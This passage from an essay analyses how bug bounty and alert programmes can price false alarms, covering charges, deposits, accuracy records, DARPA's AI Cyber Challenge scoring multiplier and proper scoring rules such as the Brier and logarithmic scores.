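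Oyama and colleagues modelled what happens when a platform makes participation more burdensome. In their main numerical example, with the bounty unchanged, the number of expert researchers fell from about 26 to 9. Attackers, who bore none of the burden, then faced less competition for the same flaws. In a version where the company could choose the best new bounty, it raised the payment by 13% but kept only 42% of the researchers, and its total costs still rose. The added burden did the most harm to companies with the most to lose from an attack.

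The model probably overstates the danger of a false-alarm charge, because it contains no junk reports, which are the main reason for having a charge. When reports were expensive enough to process, a company that left its bounty unchanged even gained from the extra burden. The modelled burden also falls on every researcher, whereas a charge falls mostly on inaccurate ones. At $52 per false alarm, a reporter who is right 90% of the time pays about $5 per flag on average, and one who is right 15% of the time pays $44. Even the smaller charge reduces a skilled reporter's earnings, so the bounty has to be high enough to cover it.

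### Different prices for different severities

A single bounty and a single false-alarm charge work badly when some finds matter much more than others. In this table, a check always costs $500 and the bounty is always a tenth of the find's value.

| Value of a real find | Programme's threshold | Bounty | Matching charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50% | $100 | $98 |
| $10,000 | 5% | $1,000 | $52 |
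| $100,000 | 0.5% | $10,000 | $49 |

The bounty grows a hundredfold while the charge falls by half. If a programme used the middle row for everything, reporters would expect to lose money by flagging a 2% chance of a $100,000 flaw. They would not send those flags, which are worth $2,000 on average and cost $500 to check. The programme would also receive flags with a 10% chance of revealing a $1,000 flaw, which are worth only $100 on average and cost the same to check.

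If reporters chose the severity category themselves, they would have a reason to call every flaw critical. Google publishes the maximum payment for each kind of flaw, but its reviewers decide what each report earns.

### Becker's argument about punishment and detection

In *Crime and Punishment*, Gary Becker (1968) applied this kind of reasoning to crime. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time, allowing for the chance and severity of punishment. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves the incentive the same. Police and courts are expensive, while a fine is a transfer that costs society almost nothing. Becker therefore concluded that the cheapest policy for such people combines a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous fine.

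The argument supports using quick, careless checks and large charges to deter fabricated flags. With a $1,000 bounty, a $52 charge removes the profit from fabrication if the checker catches 95% of fabricated flags. The charge must be about $1,000 if the checker catches half of them, and about $9,000 if it catches a tenth.

The argument does not apply well to honest mistakes. Becker's offenders have chosen to offend, whereas a reporter with a 40% chance of being right doesn't know whether the flag is a false alarm. With the $9,000 charge and a checker that catches a tenth of wrong flags, this reporter would gain $400 on average but face a 6% chance of losing $9,000. Many people would refuse that gamble. The rest would keep sending honest false alarms, and the programme would pay bounties for most of them and act on them as if they were real. Becker himself saw a practical limit to severity,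 since judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

He also showed that if every offender were caught, the right fine would equal the harm done plus the cost of catching the offender. For a false alarm, that is H + K, where H is the extra harm and K is the cost of the check. This gives the $500 charge that went with the $9,500 bounty. A programme that pays a smaller bounty has to reduce the charge as well.

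Becker also found that more harmful offences deserve heavier punishment and more effort at detection. By the same reasoning, a false fraud alert that freezes a customer's account should cost the reporter more than one that wastes an hour of a clerk's time. He extended the analysis to people who benefit others, such as inventors, and thought cash prizes had much the same advantages as fines. He noted that awarding a prize requires a difficult estimate of what the invention is worth, and a programme must likewise estimate V.

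### When reporters can't pay the charge

Becker recognised that fines stop working when the harm is greater than the offender's resources. He suggested letting people pay in instalments, with other punishments for those who still could not pay. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that large whistleblower rewards need criminal penalties for fraudulent reports, because personal wealth limits how much someone can pay in fines. Prison may be appropriate for deliberate fraud, but it would be absurd to imprison someone for a mistaken bug report.

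A limit on the charge also limits the bounty. If a programme can collect no more than $10 from a reporter, a $1,000 bounty gives a reporting threshold of 1.1%. To bring the threshold back to 5%, the programme would have to cut the bounty to $210, and skilled people would then search less.

Even an affordable charge can add up before a reporter earns their first bounty. If each flag has a 15% chance of being right, there is about a one-in-five chance that the first ten are all wrong. The reporter would then have paid $520 in charges, which could drive out a newcomer without savings even if their flags were worth having.

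## Ways to collect the charge: fees, deposits, accuracy records and score multipliers

With a $1,000 bounty and a $1 cost to prepare each report, a charge of about $52 per false alarm sets the reporting threshold at 5%. A programme can't easily bill anonymous reporters, so it has to collect the charge another way.

The simplest way to collect the charge is a fee on every flag, right or wrong. A flag with a 5% chance of being right earns $50 on average, so a $49 fee and the $1 of preparation use up the whole gain. The programme returns a deposit when the flag is right, so the deposit has to be slightly larger than the fee, about $52, to give the same 5% threshold.

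| Chance that the flag is right | Average cost of a $49 fee | Average cost of a $52 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $49 | $49 |
| 15% | $49 | $44 |
| 50% | $49 | $26 |
| 90% | $49 | $5 |

A fee and a deposit deter the same guesses, but the fee takes almost twice as much from a reporter who is right half the time. A programme could make up for this with a larger bounty. A $52 fee with a $1,052 bounty leaves reporters as well off as a $52 deposit with a $1,000 bounty. But the larger bounty doesn't help someone whose flag is right but earns nothing, such as a person who reports a flaw a day after somebody else.

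One advantage of the fee is that the programme gains nothing from rejecting a report beyond the $1,000 it saves. If it keeps forfeited deposits instead, it gains another $52 from each rejection.

Other instruments use the reporter's record or future earnings instead of cash.

| Instrument | Cost of a wrong flag | Cost of a right flag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable fee | The fee | The fee | Accurate reporters pay as much per flag as careless ones |
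| Deposit | The deposit | Nothing, once it comes back | Newcomers need cash, and the programme gains by rejecting |
| Deduction from later bounties | Part of a future payment | Nothing | People who never earn a bounty never pay |
| Minimum accuracy record | A worse record | Nothing; the record improves | Newcomers have no record, and veterans have room for guesses |
| Limit on the number of reports | One of a few places | One of a few places | It holds back the most productive people |
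| Suspension | A risk of losing the account | Nothing | A new account costs little |

Deductions work only if reporters keep the same account. Someone whose flags have a 1% chance of being right would typically owe about $5,100 in charges before earning a first bounty, and the whole bounty would go toward that debt. If the same person opened a new account for every report, the charges would never be collected, and they would earn $9 per report on average.

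A minimum accuracy rate limits a reporter's average but not individual flags. If the minimum is 50%, someone who was right on 90 of 100 flags can send 80 worthless ones before falling to the minimum. Someone already at the minimum has a reason to hold back a flag with a 40% chance of being right, even though the programme would want it.

A limit of four reports lets one person send four hopeless guesses but forces another, who has ten possible finds that each have an even chance of being right, to hold back six. In the earlier example, where a real find is worth $10,000 and a check costs $500, each of those six is worth $4,500 on average to the programme.

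### Fees and deposits in use

In 2002 the security researcher Stuart Schechter proposed that testers pay the cost of processing their reports. Laszka and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody did this because it would keep too many people away. Since then, at least two organisations have started charging reporters.

The Ethereum Foundation, which pays bounties for flaws in the software behind the Ethereum blockchain, accepts a report only after the sender has burned some ether, the blockchain's currency. Burning destroys the money, so the foundation can't profit from rejecting reports. It doesn't refund the burned ether, even if the report is correct. In its guidance for AI agents, the foundation describes the burn as small and calls it an anti-spam measure.

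A small fee can't set a sensible threshold for very large bounties. The Ethereum Foundation pays up to $2,000 for a low-severity flaw and up to $1 million for a critical one. If the burn were worth $10 and a report cost $1 to prepare, the threshold would be about 0.6% for a $2,000 bounty and about one in 90,000 for a $1 million bounty. The burn would still discourage someone from sending thousands of reports, but the foundation probably filters out more by requiring a working demonstration with every report. It discards reports without one and does not reply.

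HackenProof, which hosts bounty programmes, lets each programme decide whether to charge a fee and how much. According to its *Report Submission Requirements*, reporters get the fee back if their report is valid or duplicates a valid one. The fee is therefore a deposit in practice, except in audits, where it is non-refundable.

HackenProof counts a report as valid only if the programme has paid a bounty for it. A programme that refuses to pay for a real but minor flaw therefore also denies the researcher the refund, unless the platform steps in, which it says it may do in borderline cases. HackenProof's top 100 researchers can ask for credit to cover the fee for an urgent report, but newcomers, who are more likely to need the money, don't qualify.

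Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, may automatically disable a bug tracker account that has submitted too many invalid reports. Its *Security Bug Bounty Program* says that such a record may also reduce payments for valid reports. The rules don't state how many invalid reports are too many or how large the reduction is, so researchers can't use them to calculate how confident to be before reporting. A cautious researcher may withhold reports that Mozilla would want, while someone who never finds a real flaw has no payments to reduce and risks only losing the account.

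Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, argues in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that deposits should become normal. He says his company has spent a lot of engineering time on worthless AI-written reports. He thinks many of their senders are making a reasonable bet, since a report with a 1% chance of success is worth sending when the recipient has to check it. He suggests a deposit of about $100. With that deposit and $1 of preparation, a report with a 1% chance of success loses money on average unless the bounty is above $10,000.

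With a $1,000 bounty, a $100 deposit would give a threshold of 9%, above the 5% the programme wants. But Cohen would also return the deposit for most honest mistakes. If half the deposits on wrong flags were returned, the average charge for a wrong flag would fall to $50 and the threshold to just under 5%. He accepts that people will argue about which mistakes are honest, and would fall back on a fee with refunds at the programme's discretion.

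He also sees a risk that someone could set up a fraudulent bounty programme for a fake project full of security holes, keep the deposits and never pay a bounty. A reader suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity. A programme that wrongly rejected a report would then not gain the deposit, but it would still avoid paying the bounty. The reader also suggested copying Sherlock, a security-contest platform that, by the reader's account, pays only people with at least two valid finds and more than 20% of their reports valid.

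Cohen's deposit is only a proposal, and the Ethereum Foundation and HackenProof describe their rules without giving results, so these sources don't show how many junk or real reports a fee stops.

### Fines for false burglar alarms

Cities have charged for false burglar alarms for decades. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (2020) reports that 94% to 99% of the burglar alarms police respond to are false, and estimates that a solution could free resources equal to 35,000 US police officers.

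Cities have tried fixed fines, fines that rise with each repeat and even criminal charges, yet well over 90% of alarm activations are still false. Fines may still have reduced false alarms, because this percentage can stay high even when many are prevented. Suppose 98 of every 100 alarms are false and fines prevent half of those. Of the 51 alarms that remain, 49 are false, or 96%. Even if fines prevented nine in ten, 83% of the remaining alarms would be false. The number of false alarms per installed system would be a better measure.

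To collect fines, a city also has to know whom to charge. Los Angeles had an estimated 300,000 alarms in 2004, and officials saw lists of the alarm companies' customers as key to enforcing the city's new policy. The Los Angeles Times' *New Burglar Alarm Policy Cuts Calls, Officials Say, but False Alarms Persist* reported that the policy was a compromise. The police commission had first planned to restrict responses to verified alarms but backed down.

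Other cities did adopt that stricter rule, known as verified response, under which police come only after the alarm company confirms a break-in, usually through a guard or a camera. In Salt Lake City, false alarms fell by 90%, according to American City & County's *Salt Lake Police Cut False Alarms By 90 Percent*. Las Vegas started in 1991 and cut its alarm responses, also by 90%. A survey of 20 police departments, reported in the trade magazine SDM, found that dispatches fell by an average of 72%.

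These are large falls, but they partly reflect a change in who checks the alarms. The alarms still go off, and a guard whom the customer pays now checks them instead of a police officer. The survey also came from an interested party. Sonitrol, a security company that monitors alarms, commissioned it, and an alarm-industry coalition disputed it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Verified Response Successful in Controversial Study*.

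The effect on burglary is much less clear. Salt Lake City's burglaries rose by 3% in the second year, but a review of the 2001 cases found that some were shoplifting or other theft. Without those cases, burglaries had fallen by 1.9%. A change that small could have many causes. The totals also don't show how often the police arrived late, or not at all, at a real break-in that nobody had verified.

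Cities don't require verification when someone presses a panic button during a robbery, so a company that wants a quick response could describe an ordinary burglar alarm as a panic alarm. A guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends requiring verification only for ordinary alarms. For the exempt kinds, it suggests charging for every false alarm and banning the misclassification of burglar alarms. According to Police Magazine, some police departments instead stop answering burglar alarms from an address after a set number of false ones, but still respond to its panic alarms.

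### Why reporters skip validation, and three ways to change that

Laszka and colleagues compared three instruments in an economic model where people divide their time between searching for possible flaws and checking which ones are real. They report every flaw they have confirmed and every suspicion they haven't checked, and drop the ones they have found to be false.

Write D for the number of suspicions, φ for the share that are real and I for the number that the reporter validates. Then:

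right flags = φ × D

false alarms = (1 − φ) × (D − I)

If 20 of 100 suspicions are real, a reporter who validates none of them sends 20 correct flags and 80 false alarms. A reporter who validates 75 can expect to discard 60 and send 20 correct flags and 20 false alarms.

The reporter earns the bounty times φ × D, minus the value of the time spent on searching and validating. Validation takes time without changing the bounty income. It only removes false alarms, which the reporter isn't charged for, so the most profitable amount of validation is zero, whatever the bounty.

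The model then adds one of three policies:

- An accuracy threshold excludes anyone whose share of right flags is below a minimum. Reporters validate just enough to meet it. With the figures above, a 50% minimum makes them check 75 of every 100 suspicions.
- A rate limit caps the number of reports. With a cap of 40, the reporter could check 75 suspicions and send the 40 that are left. But the reporter could also stop searching after 40 suspicions, only eight of which would be real.
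- A charge for each invalid report makes validation save money. Laszka and colleagues call this a validation reward, though the version they study is a deduction. If the charge is $52 and a fifth of suspicions are real, checking one saves about $42 on average, so it is worth doing if it takes less than $42 of the reporter's time.

In the numerical example, a real find is worth ten times the cost of processing a report, and a fifth of suspicions are real. The table shows how much each policy, at its best setting, raises the programme's net benefit. In the mixed case, half the reporters are much slower at validating.

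| Policy | Everyone validates quickly | Mixed skill levels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Rate limit | 55% | 13% |
| Charge per invalid report | 69% | 52% |

In the first column, the bounty stays fixed. The formulas imply that the accuracy threshold reduces real finds by about 24%, because validation takes time and people search less. The programme still gains, but only because it has far fewer false alarms to process. If missed flaws hurt the public more than they hurt the company, the public could end up worse off.

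When participants differ in skill, the charge works best because people can respond to it differently. By the formulas, the best outcome is for the quick group to validate everything and for the slow group to validate nothing and pay the charge. The slow group's unchecked suspicions are still worth having at that price. An accuracy threshold holds both groups to the same standard, which takes the slow group a lot of effort to meet.

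The 52% gain also depends on a larger bounty, about two-thirds higher than the best bounty without a policy. With that increase, real finds rise by about 5%. At the original bounty, the gain from the charge would be only about 29%.

This fits a warning from Laszka and colleagues that when the bounty is too low, none of the three policies improves the result, and the accuracy threshold and the charge can make it worse by driving people away. The charge is especially risky. If a fifth of someone's suspicions are real, looking for more without validating them is worthwhile only if the bounty is more than four times the charge.

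All these percentages come from a model with made-up numbers. Other reasonable numbers gave similar patterns, according to the paper, but in every version the checker is always right, everyone can afford the charge and nobody invents flaws. The ranking of the policies is more useful than the size of the gains.

### Accuracy records on HackerOne

In 2015 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, began giving researchers reputation scores based on the validity of their reports. Three months later it capped the number of reports that people with low scores could send. HackerOne published the results in *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs*, and the invalid share can be calculated from them by subtraction.

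| Stage | Real flaws that the company fixed | Duplicates of these and reports marked "won't fix" | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 14% | 33% | 53% |
| After reputation scores | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| After rate limits | 23% | 41% | 36% |

In March 2016 HackerOne added an accuracy requirement that let companies set a minimum for Signal, its measure of the quality of a person's past reports. Anyone below the minimum got only a few trial reports. Laszka and colleagues wrote that the requirement and the rate limits had together reduced the share of invalid reports from 54% to around 25%. But HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*, which announced the requirement, already gave the share as 28%, so nearly all of the fall came before the requirement and can't be due to it.

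The case for using accuracy records rests more on how unevenly invalid reports were spread among researchers. In 2016, 10% of researchers produced half of the invalid reports, according to HackerOne. A year earlier, HackerOne reported that the top tenth of researchers by reputation had found 80% of the valid flaws, while the bottom half had sent nearly 60% of the invalid reports. Restricting the researchers with the worst records should therefore remove many invalid reports and few valid ones.

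These historical figures predate AI-written reports, come from a company with a product to sell, and have no comparison group. They are also percentages, so they don't show whether the number of real finds rose or fell. A platform that drove away half its newcomers might still report a very low rate of invalid reports.

Leaving room for newcomers is hard, as recent changes at Node.js show. Node.js, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, received over 30 reports between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026, more than its security team could handle. Its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) set a minimum Signal of 1.0 and at first let new researchers keep reporting. On 19 February, Node.js stopped allowing this, and people without a record now have to contact the team through a chat service.

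If every programme gave out its own trial reports, a person could use a fresh set at each one. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* now gives each person one small allowance to use across all the programmes whose minimum they don't meet. It also counts only the past 365 days, so an old mistake eventually stops mattering.

For reports from 27 July 2026, GitHub (2026) requires a minimum Signal but lets newcomers submit up to four initial reports. Four is few enough that someone whose flags are right 15% of the time, well above the 5% threshold in the example, has a 52% chance of getting them all wrong. For someone who is right half the time, the chance is 6%.

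GitHub also pays more to researchers with good records. Its public programme now pays $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one, while an invitation-only programme pays $1,000 and at least $30,000 for the same levels. Researchers qualify for the invitation-only programme by finding one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity flaws.

Given the warning about small bounties, the lower public rates look risky because they apply to the same newcomers who face the accuracy requirement. But a first critical find also makes higher payments possible later, so it is worth more than the listed $10,000 to anyone who plans to continue. GitHub has not announced any results yet.

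### The score multiplier in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

A programme that pays in points can charge for false alarms by lowering the score. DARPA, the US defence research agency, did this in the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, where AI systems from seven teams searched open-source software for flaws and repaired them without human help.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out the points. An input that triggered a flaw earned up to 2 and a repair up to 6, with fewer points for late submissions. Systems could also earn points by judging warnings from other tools and by linking related findings. DARPA then multiplied the total for each piece of software, or challenge, by:

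1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of counted submissions that were accurate. The aim was to discourage systems from finding flaws by brute-force guessing.

Because of the fourth power, the multiplier falls very little at first. Suppose a system has made nine right submissions on a challenge, worth 2 points each, and could make one more. If the new one is right, the score rises from 18 to 20. If it is wrong, accuracy falls to 90% and the score drops by only 0.0018. Submitting it therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above about 0.1%. The table repeats the calculation for systems that have also made some wrong submissions.

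| Right submissions | Wrong submissions | Accuracy | Multiplier | Lowest chance at which another submission pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 3 | 75% | 0.996 | 4.3% |
| 9 | 9 | 50% | 0.938 | 10.8% |
| 9 | 12 | 43% | 0.893 | 11.4% |
| 9 | 81 | 10% | 0.344 | 4.4% |

So the threshold rises as wrong submissions build up, peaks at about 11%, and then falls again. A system whose accuracy is already very low has less reason to be careful than one at 50%. A system with no points on a challenge also faces no immediate penalty for guessing, because any multiplier times zero is zero. It could submit nine wrong repairs, then a correct one worth 6 points, and still keep about 2 points.

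DARPA also had to decide which failures to count against accuracy. An input that didn't reproduce a crash counted as wrong, but a second working input for the same flaw had no effect. Teams therefore risked little by submitting quickly. They all tried to filter out duplicates, but submitted each input that looked new as soon as they could. A repair that broke the software's functional tests also had no effect, because DARPA regarded repeated attempts at passing tests as normal development. Surplus repairs for a flaw the system had already fixed did count as wrong.

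In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final using the competition's database, the teams' code and discussions with all seven teams. The final scores already include the penalties in this table.

| Team | Final score | Points lost to inaccuracy | Share of score lost | Accuracy of repairs | Approach to repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | 0.1% | 84% | Only with a triggering input |
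| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | 0.3% | 79% | Smallest set of repairs that covers all known inputs |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | 7.2% | 32% | Some without a triggering input, after at least 45 minutes |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 13.5 | 8.1% | 23% | Some without one, in the second half of the time allowed |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 100% | An hour's delay and five minutes of extra testing |
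| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 0.3 | 0.3% | 75% | Hourly search for the smallest set |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.1 | 10.7% | 33% | Some without one, 30 minutes before the deadline |

The penalty changed one place in the ranking. Without it, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by 227 points to 220 instead of finishing third. Three of the repairs that Theori sent without a triggering input were correct, so sending such repairs was not clearly the mistake. Team Atlanta says that it could have made them too but chose not to after long debate. Zhang and colleagues found that the wrong repairs from Theori and Fuzzing Brain came in bursts on one or two challenges, and suspect that the systems generated repairs in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

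Theori put effort into filtering its suspected flaws. One conventional code-scanning tool it used had a false-alarm rate of about 99.9%. A language model first scored each suspected flaw between 0 and 1, at a cost of about $0.001 each (Theori, 2025). An AI agent then examined only the top fifth, or fewer if money ran short, for about $0.50 each. The model by Laszka and colleagues predicts this kind of validation when wrong reports carry a charge, though Theori also had its own computing budget to protect.

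The multiplier may have influenced teams more than its size justified. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winner's technical report, describes any false submission as significantly reducing the score, although a system with 90% accuracy lost only 0.01%. Nobody ran the same contest without the multiplier, so its effect on the number of wrong submissions is unknown. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to reliability, because several systems crashed or stopped working partway through, so the multiplier was not the main cause.

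Some teams also scored lower because they were cautious. DARPA gave the systems 13 warnings to judge, eight of them real and five false. Trail of Bits answered only when it had an input that triggered the flaw, so it judged only one warning, got it right and earned 1 point. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug judged all 13, got three wrong and earned 9.7 points, the most of any team in that category.

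## Scoring flags that come with a probability

In DARPA's contest, a system that judged a warning had to call it real or false. It could not report that the warning was 70% likely to be real. A programme that asks for such a probability gets more information from each flag and can use it to decide which flags to check first.

Suppose a programme receives 100 flags, 20 of them right. The reporters put the chance of being right at 60% for 20 of the flags and at 10% for the other 80, and both figures are accurate. If the checkers have time for only 20 flags, they will find four real cases on average by picking at random and 12 by checking the flags rated at 60%.

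When flags come with a probability, the programme can also set a lower threshold for flaws that are more valuable to find. With yes-or-no flags, the reporter has to decide whether a flag meets the threshold, often without knowing what the flaw is worth or how busy the checkers are.

If the programme checks the flags with the highest stated probabilities first and pays the same bounty for all flags, every reporter has a reason to say 99%. The payment therefore has to depend on both the stated probability and the result of the check.

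### Why squaring the error works

A reporter believes a case is real with probability p and states a probability q. One simple rule deducts points equal to the gap between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the case is real and 0 if it isn't. Stating q = 40% therefore loses 0.6 points if the case is real and 0.4 if it isn't. This rule rewards exaggeration. A reporter with p = 40% loses 0.48 points on average by stating 40%, but 0.40 by stating 0%.

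Squaring the gap solves the problem. The result is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who in 1950 was the first to look for a rule that dishonest forecasters couldn't exploit, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The average penalty is:

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The term p × (1 − p) doesn't depend on what the reporter says. The term (q − p)² is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. So an honest report gives the lowest average penalty, and a misstatement raises that penalty by the square of its size. The reporter who believes 40% now loses 0.24 on average by reporting 40% and 0.40 by reporting 0%.

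A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability scores at least as well on average as reporting any other, and strictly proper if it scores better than every other report. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give this definition for forecasts of any kind, not just those about yes-or-no events.

The other common rule is the logarithmic score. Its penalty is −ln q if the case is real and −ln(1 − q) if it isn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily.

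| Stated chance of being right | Brier penalty if the flag is wrong | Logarithmic penalty if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

Nobody can pay an infinite charge, so a programme that uses the logarithmic score has to limit the probabilities reporters may state, for example to between 0.5% and 99.5%. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

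These results assume that reporters care only about their average payment. Someone who dislikes risk will shade a Brier-scored answer towards 50%, where the payment is the same whatever the outcome. One remedy is to replace the payment with a lottery for a fixed prize, in which the reporter's chance of winning is 1 minus the Brier penalty. A reporter who says 70% about a real case would have a 91% chance of the prize. Because the reporter either wins the prize or doesn't, even a cautious person does best by making a win as likely as possible, which means reporting the probability they believe.

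### Building a rule out of bounties and charges

A proper scoring rule is closely related to the bounty and charge of the earlier sections. Leave out the cost of preparing a flag, and set the bounty at 1 − t and the charge at t. A flag with probability p then earns, on average:

p × (1 − t) − (1 − p) × t = p − t

The reporter gains on average exactly when p is above the threshold t. If t is 5%, the bounty is 0.95 and the charge is 0.05, nearly the same ratio as the earlier $1,000 bounty and $52 charge.

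This payment reveals only whether the reporter's probability is above or below 5%. To learn more, the programme can offer several such bets with different thresholds. The reporter states one probability, and the programme enters the reporter in every bet whose threshold is below that probability. The table shows the result with thresholds of 5%, 20% and 50%, for a reporter who believes the chance is 30%.

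| Stated probability | Bets entered | Payment if real | Payment if not | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 5% and 20% | 1.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 60% | All three | 2.25 | −0.75 | 0.15 |

Saying 10% turns down a good bet, and saying 60% accepts a bad one. The same reasoning holds for any number of thresholds and any stakes, so every mixture of this kind is proper. With only three thresholds, 30% and 40% earn the same reward. Placing bets at every threshold from 0 to 1 removes these ties and makes the rule strictly proper.

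If every threshold has a weight of 2, the payments add up to 1 − (1 − q)² for a real case and −q² for anything else. This is the Brier penalty plus a bonus of one point for each real case. The logarithmic score is also a mixture of thresholds, with weight 1 / (t × (1 − t)) on threshold t. It gives a threshold of 1% 25 times as much weight as one of 50%, which is why it distinguishes so sharply between a 1% chance and a 0.01% chance.

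Gneiting and Raftery trace the general theory to Leonard Savage in 1971 and Mark Schervish in 1989. Savage described proper rules by the average payment an honest reporter receives at each value of p. This payment, plotted against p, must form a curve that never bends downwards. Schervish described proper rules as weighted mixtures over thresholds. The two descriptions agree because the weight on a threshold is the amount by which the curve bends there.

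A designer can therefore put the weight where mistakes are expensive. If a real find is worth $10,000 and a check costs between $100 and $2,000, depending on the software, the programme's thresholds for checking run from 1% to 20%. A rule with all its weight in that range gives reporters no reason to distinguish 50% from 90%, but this does no harm if the programme would check both flags anyway. The rule instead penalises errors that could change a decision. Saying 5% instead of 15% costs a reporter about five times as much as under the Brier rule, if the gap between the best and worst possible payments is the same.

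### Why rare cases earn so little

A serious weakness of the Brier score is that it barely rewards detection when real cases are rare. At a base rate of 1%, a reporter who says 1% for every item without looking at any of them gets an average penalty of 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01², or 0.0099 per item. Perfect detection has a penalty of zero, so it improves the score by less than 0.01 per item.

If the programme in the earlier example paid $1 minus the Brier penalty for each of the 100,000 items, it would have to know the truth about every item. Most programmes learn the truth only about the items they check. The reporter in the example flags 5,850 items, of which 900 are real, and misses another 100 real ones.

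| Reporter | Total penalty | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Says 1% for every item | 990 | $99,010 |
| Says 0% for every item | 1,000 | $99,000 |
| Reporter in the example, stating accurate probabilities | 861 | $99,139 |
| The same reporter, saying 100% for each flag and 0% for the rest | 5,050 | $94,950 |
| Perfect detection | 0 | $100,000 |

Finding 90% of the real cases earns only $129 more than not looking. The accurate probabilities in the third row are about 15% for a flagged item and 0.1% for an unflagged item. A reporter who claims certainty for each flag earns less than one who does no work.

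The logarithmic score gives more credit for partial success. The reporter in the example removes 41% of the penalty for always saying 1%, compared with 13% under the Brier score. The two rules can also rank two poor reporters differently. Under the Brier score, always saying 0% is slightly better than always saying 3%, with a penalty of 0.0100 against 0.0103. Under the logarithmic score, always saying 0% has an infinite penalty, while always saying 3% has a penalty of 0.065. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such differences persist however much data there is, so the choice of rule has to depend on the decisions the probabilities will guide.

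Meteorologists deal with low variation by using skill scores, which rescale a forecaster's average so that a reference forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. With "always 1%" as the reference, the reporter in the example has a Brier skill score of 0.13. Skill scores are easy to read, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. The formula divides by the reference forecast's penalty, which depends on what happened. If a programme calculated a skill score for each item separately, a reporter who was 50% sure would do best by saying about 0.01%, because an error on a harmless item is divided by a tiny number. The incentive to misstate fades as the average includes more independent forecasts.

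The programme can rescale safely by using numbers fixed in advance. For each outcome, it works out the penalty for a 1% answer, subtracts the reporter's penalty and multiplies the result by 101. The rule stays proper. Someone who always says 1% now earns nothing, and a perfect detector earns an average of one point per item. A fully confident flag earns 99 points if it is right and loses 101 if it is a false alarm. As with the large false-alarm charges discussed earlier, human reporters may not be able to pay this.

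### Rules that reward effort

Under any strictly proper rule, a reporter who looks more closely can expect a better score if what they learn changes their estimate. How much better depends on the rule, which matters when looking closely takes a lot of effort.

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that when the reward for an item can vary by only a limited amount, the rule that gives the strongest incentive to do the work is a single bet with its threshold at the base rate. With a limit of one point and a 1% base rate, one version awards 1 point for a correct flag and deducts about 0.01 for a false alarm. The reporter in the example would earn about 850 points for the 100,000 items under this version. Under the Brier rule, the same reporter would earn 129 points more than by not looking.

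The two rules pay almost the same for perfect detection, with 1,000 points for the single bet and 990 for the Brier rule. The Brier rule's particular weakness is therefore that it pays too little for imperfect detection. Both totals for perfect work are low because payments are limited, and no choice of formula can avoid this. When cases are rare, a programme has to either accept large payments on a few items or offer little reward for searching.

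The designer also needs a rough idea of the base rate. If the best rule offers an average gain of 0.01 points for doing the work, the Brier rule guarantees only 0.0001 points. The paper proves that no rule chosen without knowing the base rate can guarantee more than about 0.0009 points.

The single bet rewards any flag with more than a 1% chance of being right, although the programme in the example wants only those above 5%, and it doesn't show which flags to check first. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* notes that a slight change makes the bet strictly proper while keeping almost all of the incentive to work. A programme could, for instance, add a small Brier payment, but this would give reporters only a small reason to state their exact probability.

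In practice, a reporter can also choose how much to investigate. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, model this with a biased coin. An expert must state the chance that tomorrow's flip will land heads, and can flip the coin today as often as they like, at a fixed cost per flip. Every possible bias is equally likely at first. The expert stops when another flip would cost more than they expect it to add to their score.

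When flips are cheap, the expert's average error is proportional to the fourth root of the cost of a flip, so halving the error requires cutting that cost to a sixteenth. The error is also proportional to a number that Neyman and colleagues call the incentivization index, which depends only on the scoring rule. They use the index to find the rule that gives the smallest error for a given average payment. By their formula, the logarithmic score gives an error about 3% larger than that minimum, and the Brier score gives one about 10% larger.

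These differences are small because the coin's bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In that case, a programme can reasonably pick a rule for its simplicity. The gap is much larger in the rare-case example because nearly all the probabilities are close to zero, where the Brier rule gives little reward for telling them apart.

### Training a language model to state its confidence

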